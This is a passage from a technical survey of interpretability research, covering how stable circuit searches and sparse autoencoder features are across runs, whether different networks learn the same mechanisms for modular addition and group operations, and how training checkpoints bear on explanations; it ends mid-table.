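One study ran its whole procedure 40 times with different seeds on each of 100 image classes. The average Jaccard index was 0.97, and the ten least stable classes stayed above 0.95. The 0.97 isn't comparable with the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found, because every run used the same images for each class and only the random deletions changed. An ordinary search on fixed images has no random step, so it would presumably score 1.

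Searching again on different kinds of images is a harder test. When Anani and colleagues moved from standard photographs to unusual settings or deliberately difficult pictures, certified circuits for the same object generally overlapped more than ordinary ones. The exception was a collection of images of objects outside the classifier's categories, where both kinds varied a lot.

Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits are smaller and more accurate. On standard photographs, certified circuits were right 95% of the time using about a third of the channels (the units of this type of network), while ordinary circuits were right 83% of the time using 70%. But each circuit is tested only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score. On deliberately difficult pictures, the full network was right 7% of the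 time and the certified circuits 94%. Because the certified circuits succeed where the network fails, they do not reproduce its behaviour, and their accuracy is weak evidence about its mechanism.

The results for GPT-2 small are more convincing, because the full model was already right on all the standard prompts. Certified circuits matched it with 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary EAP-IG circuits, depending on the task.

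Abstaining can also remove real parts of a mechanism. In the earlier example of a behaviour that needs any two of three connections, each connection appears in about two thirds of the searches. A majority vote keeps all three, but a 95% threshold rejects them all, so the certified circuit is empty. In the image experiments, certified circuits were more accurate than circuits chosen by majority vote, but accuracy was again measured only on the target class.

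### From stable to true

A search can return the same result every time and still be wrong. In the OR network, nodes A and B are redundant. If a search scores each node by disabling it alone, both score zero on every input, so the search always excludes both. A search that tries to remove B first and then A always returns {A}, which omits B.

If the second search tries the nodes in random order, it returns {A} half the time and {B} the other half, with an average Jaccard index of 0.5 between runs. It is less stable than before but more informative, because its results together identify both nodes. A researcher who chose the more stable method would miss the redundancy.

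Researchers can often tell what causes instability. If the cause is sampling noise, overlap should rise as they add prompts. If it is redundancy, adding prompts won't help, because {A} will still be no better than {B}, and the different circuits should do equally well on each other's prompts. Méloux and colleagues found that the overlaps for GPT-2 small sometimes formed separate clusters, as they would if the search switched between a few distinct circuits. They caution that a handful of borderline connections could produce the same pattern, and that instability does not prove that several explanations are equally good.

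Circuits can also differ because the searches measure different things. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise, with strengths from 0.01 to 5, to the model's representation of the words. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap was most erratic at around 0.2. Searches with weak noise find the parts that respond to a slight disturbance, while searches with strong noise find those that matter when the words are almost unrecognizable, so two different circuits can both be correct. If this explains the differences, repeated searches at one strength should agree much better than searches at different strengths.

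Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report a distribution over circuits instead of just one. For the OR network, a search in random order would find {A} or {B} with a probability of one half each. This split would give a researcher a reason to force each node on separately.

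## Do repeated runs of a sparse autoencoder find the same features?

Researchers can build circuits from SAE features as well as from attention heads, but a circuit built from features can't be more stable than the features themselves. An SAE starts training from random directions set by the seed. If different seeds lead to different dictionaries, two researchers may describe the same layer using different features before either has searched for a circuit.

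### Why two runs can differ

Training adjusts the directions in small steps to reduce the error. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the training objective has many local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change would improve. The starting directions influence which one a run reaches.

The size of the dictionary also matters. Suppose a layer represents three equally common concepts, but the dictionary has room for only two. Any two reduce the error equally, so different runs may keep different pairs. If the dictionary has room for four, one concept can take up two features, and which concept does so may vary between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, created both situations using artificial activity with known true features, and scored agreement from 0 to 1. With room for 160 features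 and only 80 true ones, the learned features matched the true ones at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. With room for 80 features and 800 true ones, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60.

Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary under ideal conditions. The SAE must reconstruct the activity exactly with *k* active features, and no two combinations of *k* features may produce the same activity. (A dictionary in which f₁ + f₂ equals 2f₁ + f₃ breaks the second condition.) The theorem also requires a suitable set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where *d* is the number of features in the dictionary and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of them. For 16,384 features with 64 active, this is more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Real SAEs also reconstruct activity only approximately, so the theorem shows that uniqueness is possible but not that any trained SAE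 achieves it.

### Matching features across runs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to match the features before they can compare two runs. They usually measure the cosine similarity between the features' directions. In the simplest method, each feature's match is the most similar feature in the other run, even if several features share a match. One-to-one matching uses each feature once and chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity. Song and colleagues report the average similarity of these pairs, the mean correlation coefficient:

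MCC = (1/n) × (largest total of |cosine| over all one-to-one pairings of the *n* features)

For example, suppose that run 1 finds three directions in a plane, at 0°, 20° and 90°, and run 2 finds directions at 10°, 80° and 90°. Their cosines are:

| Run 1 | 10° in run 2 | 80° in run 2 | 90° in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 20° | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

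By best cosine, the runs seem to agree completely, because every feature in run 1 has a match of at least 0.98 in run 2. But one-to-one matching has to pair the feature at 20° with the one at 80°, so only two of the three pairs exceed 0.7, the usual threshold for a shared feature. The MCC, which is the mean cosine of the matched pairs, is 0.83.

With real dictionaries, the two matching methods give almost the same result. A more important choice is whether to compare only the decoder direction, which a feature adds to the reconstruction, or also the encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if both directions give the same match and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

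### How much two runs share

By this standard, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others.

Later studies used different networks and standards. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, each compared three runs on the same layer of Pythia-70M. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tested a tiny SAE that sorts a reasoning model's sentences into 15 types.

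| Study | Network | Dictionary size | What counts as shared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Both directions match in another run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Both directions match in another run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder direction matches in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder direction matches in both other runs | 64% |
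| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Both directions match across three runs | under 2% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | One-to-one match in another run | 93% |

The two results for Pythia-70M differ greatly, so the share of matching features is hard to interpret without the dictionary size, the matching rule and the amount of training. Lim and colleagues found that features became much more stable between 50 million and one billion tokens of training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already nearly as good at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction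 is poor evidence that an SAE's features have stabilized.

More training doesn't make every feature reappear reliably across runs. In GPT-2, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. Their best SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an MCC of 0.80, while two sets of random directions of the same size would score roughly 0.15. Of the matched pairs, 83% had a cosine above 0.58. But they tuned each type of SAE to maximize the MCC, and because the MCC averages the cosines of matched pairs, a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features are shared.

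Results also differ on which type of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest features on each input, were more consistent than standard SAEs, which penalize activity. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues' standard SAE had many rarely active features, which lowered its average consistency, so the ranking may depend on how each SAE was trained.

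### Dictionary size and sparsity

Even with the same seed, a larger dictionary tends to split features, and a smaller one may merge them. In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, an SAE may have one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". If the "lion" feature also encodes the first letter, the general feature can be inactive on "lion", so one feature is active instead of two. The general feature's label, "starts with L", is then wrong for that word.

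Splitting and absorption complicate matching. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features with identical directions may never be active together, and that two with perpendicular directions may always be active together. If a feature splits into two equally active halves with the same direction, each half has a decoder cosine of 1 with the original, but its activity pattern has a similarity of only √½, or about 0.71, with the original's. One-to-one matching pairs one half with the original and leaves the other without a proper match, although the two dictionaries contain the same information.

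Paulo and Belrose found that runs overlapped less as they enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the second effect on GPT-2:

| Active features (*k*) | Variation in activity explained | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5% |
| 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
| 80 | 90.2% | 50% | 12% |

In Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable with *k* = 64 active features but only 3% with *k* = 256, and most of the dictionary was never active at the higher setting. The model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so allowing 256 active features probably constrains the dictionary very little. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of these differences, since Paulo and Belrose note that it gets worse with fewer active features and longer training, both of which make runs agree more.

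Choosing settings only for stability would lead to very small or very sparse dictionaries that explain less of the network's activity. An SAE with one feature would probably find the same direction in every run, but it would explain too little of the activity to be of much use.

### Methods that enforce stability

One way to make runs agree is to restrict the directions an SAE can learn. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activity, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Because averaging over hundreds of millions of examples is impractical, the method first summarizes the data as 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version also lets each direction move a small distance away from the averages. On the image network DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained almost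 exactly as much of the activity as a TopK SAE.

Requiring each feature to be a weighted average of cluster centres may be a weak restriction. If the centres are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), no average of them points along (−1, 1). But Fel and colleagues standardize the activity first, which normally shifts its mean to zero. The three centres then surround the origin, and a short arrow in any direction is an allowed average. The stability could instead come from the starting point. In their published code, each feature starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres start with the same dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traced the stability of archetypal SAEs to their initialization and to the metric. If runs agree because they started in the same place, their agreement is little evidence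 that the features are correct.

Fel and colleagues did find independent evidence for their method. They made collages of four objects and checked whether some feature indicated each object's presence. The relaxed SAEs were right about 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK SAEs. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of possible objects, so the improvement is substantial. It is unclear whether the method works as well on language, because Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

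Jedryszek and Crook penalized large weights when training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). This raised the share of active features that recurred across seeds from under 2% to about 35%, but in one SAE it cut the number of active features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. With the penalty, adding a feature's direction to the model's activity changed the model's text as intended in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%, counting only features for which a language model could write an explanation. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their SAE with an ordinary one of that size.

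Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much of the activity as an ordinary SAE. Some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

### Real features or easy ones?

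When runs agree on only some features, the shared features may be the ones the network uses. Or they may just be frequent and therefore easy to find, while each run finds a different subset of rarer features that the network also uses.

Features that activate more often tend to be more consistent across runs. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, matched features that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most frequent group had 0.96. But Lim and colleagues found that frequency was a weak predictor of stability. When they compared a stable feature with an unstable one, the stable feature was the more frequent of the two 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The closeness of a feature's direction to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary was a better predictor, at 82%. The two results are compatible because few of Lim and colleagues'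 features were as rare as those Song and colleagues found least consistent.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether stable features matter more to the network than unstable ones. They removed random groups of stable features from an SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2, then did the same with unstable features. Because unstable features tend to be less active, the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the unstable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

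This supports the view that stable features are more important, but a less important feature can still be real. A feature for a rare disease could determine the next word in a few medical texts and have almost no effect on the average prediction error. Some features without a good match are easy to interpret. One of Paulo and Belrose's was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with the feature paired with it in the other run was only 0.10.

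A third possibility is that the unstable features are different ways of describing the same part of the activity. Directions at 0° and 90° span the same plane as directions at 45° and 135°, but no direction in one pair has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a direction in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from one run occupied nearly the same subspace as those from another, even though the individual features rarely matched. They then created artificial data with 80 true features that pointed in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. All 100 were real, so a feature's failure to reappear is not evidence that it is spurious.

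Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a feature is correct, because every run optimizes the same objective. In the earlier example of sound clips in which speech and music always occur together, every run could learn their sum instead of either one. The studies of GPT-2, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M also used the same data order in every run, which Lim and colleagues think makes the runs easier to match.

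Li tested whether matched features have the same effect on a network's output. Li removed a feature from a layer of an image network, separately did the same with its match from another run, and compared the resulting changes in the network's final output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Depending on the network, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions.

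Li also found a cheaper test that gave the wrong answer for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting. It measures the same kind of error at the layer itself:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here *c* is the cosine of the two decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of their activity patterns, and *r* is the strength of the second feature relative to the first. Even if two features are always active together (ρ = 1), a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of at least 0.51, twice the limit. Many pairs that researchers count as shared would therefore exceed the limit, as would each half of a split feature, which gives an error of 0.5 when compared with the original.

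Li's test compares features one to one, so it can't show whether two runs divide the same group of features differently. A researcher could test that by separately removing the whole subspace that each run's unstable features occupy and comparing the effects on the network's output.

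## Does it matter if other networks learn the same mechanism?

Two SAE runs on the same layer may agree only because they share an objective. Agreement between separately trained networks could be better evidence, because each network could have learned something different. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, a mechanism found in many networks is more likely to be the right explanation of any one of them.

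Evidence from other networks counts for more if every network trained on the task must learn the same mechanism. Suppose explanations M and N compete, and a test on one network favours M by 2 to 1. If all the networks must run the same mechanism, ten such tests on different networks, if independent, together favour M by 1,024 to 1. If each network can run either mechanism, tests on other networks show only how common each one is. For example, if 45 of 50 other networks ran M, a simple estimate, (45 + 1) / (50 + 2), gives the network being explained an 88% chance of running M too. That network may still be an exception, and evidence from it that favoured N by more than about 8 to 1 would outweigh the estimate.

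Both calculations also assume that the tests err independently. A test that reports M whatever a network does would report it in all 50.

### Adding on a clock face

Researchers have studied whether different networks learn the same mechanism most closely in small networks trained on modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. With *p* = 12 this is clock arithmetic, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms in transformers trained with *p* = 59.

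Both algorithms start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. With *p* = 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).

The Clock algorithm, which other researchers had discovered earlier, adds the two angles using the identities

cos(u + v) = cos u × cos v − sin u × sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u × cos v + cos u × sin v

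Here the first gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the second gives (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point, so the answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1. The algorithm has to multiply activations together, which attention can do.

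The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07), which is inside the circle at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is also at 15 degrees, and that of 5 and 8 is on the opposite side, at 195. The network then has to double the angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ordinary neurons compute absolute values easily. For the first pair, the approximation gives about 27 degrees, and the nearest number is 1.

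The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer on another.

The algorithms therefore predict different scores. If *w* is the angle of one step, the scores for an answer *c* are

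Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a Pizza network less confident when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. For 10 + 3, the factor is only 0.26.

### One algorithm or two?

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer whose attention was fixed at a constant value with an ordinary one. They measured "distance irrelevance", which is close to 0 if the score for the right answer depends mainly on the difference between the inputs. They also measured whether the output responds the same way to small changes in either input, as it does in the Pizza algorithm but not in the Clock algorithm.

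| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the response to the two inputs | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The first network fits the Pizza algorithm and the second fits the Clock. When Zhong and colleagues strengthened attention from the first network's level to the second's, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. A researcher who had studied only ordinary transformers could have found the Clock repeatedly and wrongly expected the other networks to use it too.

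Many networks may have used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The cutoff for counting a network as circular was strict, so some of the others may have been close to circular.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

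Neurons can compute something similar with waves. If *p* = 66, a neuron that computes cos(2π × 11a/66) has the same output for all numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6. If *p* = 67, a prime, the pattern is only approximate: the neuron outputs 1.00 for 0, 0.996 for 6 and 0.98 for 12. Each wave narrows down the answer, and several together identify it. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if neurons compute waves with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of *p*. They found this growth in Clock, Pizza and simpler networks.

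This is good evidence of a shared strategy, but the strategy is more abstract than either algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. The shared description is not enough to predict whether a network's confidence will fall when the inputs are far apart, so predicting this still requires choosing between the Clock and the Pizza. Not every network used few frequencies, either, since those with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the inputs learned about *p*/2 of them.

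Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not arise in practice. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network and examined groups of neurons with the same frequency. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the input to these neurons, and the points formed the same disc as in a Pizza network. They also trained hundreds of networks and found that neurons in both kinds of transformer usually responded most strongly when the two inputs were nearly equal.

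Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a larger difference in their other measurements. They used a distance that is 0 when two sets of measurements have the same distribution. Between the two kinds of transformer, this distance was 0.03 for the position of the neurons' peaks, 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for the similarity of the response to the two inputs. The largest distance between any two designs on that last measure was 1.35. They nonetheless describe the two kinds of transformer as very close on all measures. They also report that some neurons in ordinary transformers carry a term that depends on the sum of the inputs, because attention acts as a weak multiplier. The evidence seems more consistent with a mixture in which ordinary transformers perform part of the Clock's computation in attention and the rest as a Pizza network would.

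### The dispute over shuffles

A second dispute concerns networks that combine shuffles. Given two ways of shuffling five cards, the network must identify which of the 120 possible shuffles has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Mathematicians call such a collection of operations a group, and modular addition is another example.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, a grid of numbers. Multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. To score an answer *c*, the network multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal. The total is highest when *c* is correct, because undoing *c* then puts every card back in its place. The Clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices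 are rotations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron checks whether a particular card ends up in a particular position. It receives two numbers, one that depends on where the first shuffle puts the card and one that depends on which position the second shuffle moves to the target. The numbers cancel exactly when the card reaches the target. This is called the coset account because the shuffles that put a given card in a given position form a coset. A network with enough of these checks can identify the combined shuffle.

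The accounts are hard to separate because they predict similar outputs. Suppose there are three cards and the correct result is the order BCA. In the simplest representation, the sum of the diagonal is the number of cards that return to their places, which is the number of positions where an answer agrees with BCA. Counting passed position checks gives the same totals:

| Answer | BCA | BAC | ACB | CBA | ABC | CAB |
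|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's outputs, but Stander and colleagues prove that position checks would produce a similar correlation. Their main disagreement is about what happens inside the network. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrix of the combined shuffle from the neurons' activity. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a one-number representation that records whether a shuffle is odd or even.

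Finding the same mechanism in other networks could not show which explanation was right, because each team kept finding its own. Chughtai and colleagues confirmed theirs on seven groups and two network designs, with four seeds each. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron in 228 networks behaved as their coset account predicts.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, explain why both teams kept succeeding. For five cards, one representation can be pictured as five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions, one per card. Each shuffle rearranges the arrows. Every neuron follows one arrow for each of the two inputs. Its activity therefore comes from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and is the same for all shuffles that send its arrow to the same place, as Stander and colleagues said. A function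 with both properties must have this arrow structure. Both teams described the neurons correctly but did not fully explain how the neurons work together.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of a network's minimum accuracy. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of 100 networks, though they accept that their translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. The arrow account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. Inspection showed that another 45 departed from the arrow account, for example by leaving out some pairs of arrows, even though all 100 networks had the same design and task.

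### What varies from seed to seed

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They found evidence only for the weak form. Across 50 seeds, networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still lists as an open problem which representations a network will learn.

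Variation in what networks learn can be evidence. Two of the representations for five cards use matrices of the same size, but networks learned one much more often than the other, so size alone can't explain the difference. On the arrow account, the more common representation needs at least 5 arrows and 25 neurons, and the other needs 10 arrows and 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues found that the number of arrows correctly ranks all the representations by how often networks learned them. They knew the ranking when they proposed the account, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, but the other two accounts don't explain the ranking. Counting how many networks contain a mechanism would not have revealed this evidence.

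A theory of training would give a better reason to expect other networks to learn the same mechanism than a count of the networks that have learned it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that each neuron in a two-layer network settles on a single frequency, and that its outgoing wave is shifted by twice as much as its incoming one. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a more general form of modular addition. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that training one neuron alone does not always produce a single frequency. So the pattern depends on the training conditions, and a network trained under other conditions could lack it.

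### Comparing language models

Nobody has a complete explanation of any large language model, so we can't yet compare two models by comparing complete explanations of them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva, offers a way to test whether two networks share a mechanism without first identifying it.

The method needs a circuit for the behaviour in each network. It creates variants of a network by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. It then asks whether a network's activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of the other network, treating two sets of activity as similar if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. If the networks share a mechanism, the other network should look like just another variant, and each should win about half the time. The score, called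 congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where *n* is the number of rounds, each with one comparison per network, and *s* is the number of comparisons that the network's own variant wins. With ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. If the variant wins all 20, congruity is 0. If it wins 10, congruity is 1, and if it wins 13, congruity is 0.7.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, built them into transformers, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between these sorting algorithms and the two that count.

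Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the "John and Mary" task. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two cross-family pairs of models had unexpectedly high scores, which they can't fully explain.

The results agree with the earlier circuits, but models in one family share a design and training data, which could make their activity similar even if they solved the task differently. A stricter test would compare two models from one family that are known to use different mechanisms. A shared design doesn't guarantee the same circuit, since GPT-2 small relied on more attention heads than the five models with the same design that He, Wu and colleagues studied.

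The method also depends on the circuits being correct. If a circuit leaves out a backup pathway, the variants may have altered part of the mechanism. A high score shows only that an explanation of one network should apply to the other, so an explanation that is wrong for the first will probably be wrong for the second too.

Comparing individual features across networks requires a baseline from within a single network. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, so SAEs from two different models could share as few even if the models represented exactly the same things. Comparisons of whole layers also need a baseline. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared modular addition networks trained with two learning rules, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Networks trained with different rules scored 0.69, but two networks trained with the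 standard rule and different seeds scored only 0.57. Without the 0.57 baseline, 0.69 could look like evidence that the rules produce different solutions.

### When the method supplies the agreement

A researcher who applies one method to every network may find the same mechanism each time because of the method. For example, Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in a Pizza network trained on modular addition, and found that the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the outputs, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, each formula explained 81% of the variation in artificial outputs generated by the other. Someone who fitted only the Clock formula to 100 networks could therefore score fairly well on all of them and conclude that the Clock is universal, even if all 100 were Pizzas.

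Fitting both formulas solves this problem, provided that the researcher has thought of both. Distance irrelevance also separates the Clock from the Pizza better than explained variance does. It was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network that *Grokking Can Be Steered* tested, far from the Pizza range. But this doesn't establish that the networks run the Clock, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high distance irrelevance in networks that keep the two inputs separate. They interpret these as a third arrangement, shaped like the surface of a doughnut.

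Assumptions can also rule out a mechanism in advance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the Clock's arrangement can't occur if every first-layer neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, and the shifts of the two waves follow the same distribution. The argument that the Clock is absent therefore depends on how well real neurons fit that description. McCracken and colleagues give good evidence that most do, since replacing first-layer neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy intact. But neurons that carry a term for the sum of the inputs don't fit, and a Clock would show up in those neurons.

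The most direct check is to apply the method to a network known to use a different mechanism. Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with interventions such as reversing the sign of one input, which reduced accuracy to 0%, and reversing both, which changed nothing. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests in 128 networks was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed, because a network with a different mechanism could pass them too.

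## Can training history show which explanation is right?

Developers can save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can then run the same tests on each checkpoint to see whether the parts that an explanation describes formed when the behaviour appeared.

### Leftovers from training

In *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra (2023) compares trained networks to living things. For centuries, Europeans saw a bird that fed a cuckoo chick as a generous host, until Darwin's work on evolution suggested that the cuckoo was exploiting it. Similarly, a structure in a finished network may be a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that was never useful.

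Ablation may not reveal that a part of a network is left over from earlier in training. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output, and another part that formed later subtracts 3. Removing either part alone makes the output wrong, so each seems essential, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. Saphra also points out that ablation can put a network in a state unlike any that occurred in training, so the network may fail even if the removed part plays no role in its main strategy.

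The reply is that a finished network's behaviour depends only on its weights and its input. If someone copied the weights by hand into a new network, the copy would respond to every input and intervention exactly as the original does, despite having no training history. Removing both parts at once exposes the leftover regardless of which formed first, so history only helps a researcher decide what to remove together. Saphra partly agrees. She writes that causal claims need interventions, and that some claims need no history, since people knew that eyes see long before they knew about evolution.

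Training history can both help and mislead, as the four-neuron XOR network shows. Suppose that at an early checkpoint its output was P − 2Q + 0.2X + 0.2Y, which already gives the right answer on all four inputs. Setting P to zero at that checkpoint makes the network wrong on (1, 0), where the output falls from 1.2 to 0.2. In the finished network, X and Y are at full strength, so setting P to zero changes no answer. The early checkpoint reveals a role for P that redundancy later hides. But a researcher who keeps only the parts that mattered when the behaviour appeared will choose P and Q and leave out X and Y, which are half of the finished network's computation.

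### Measures built from a proposed mechanism

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used checkpoints to follow one mechanism as it formed. They trained small transformers on 30% of the possible sums in modular addition with *p* = 113. The networks soon got every training sum right but failed on new sums until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when their accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

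Nanda and colleagues had already concluded that the finished network runs the Clock algorithm on five circles. They used that explanation to define two measures. Restricted loss is the prediction error when the output keeps only the terms the algorithm computes on those circles. Excluded loss is the prediction error on the training sums when only those terms are removed from the output.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Error on new sums | Interpretation |
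|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High | The network memorizes the training sums |
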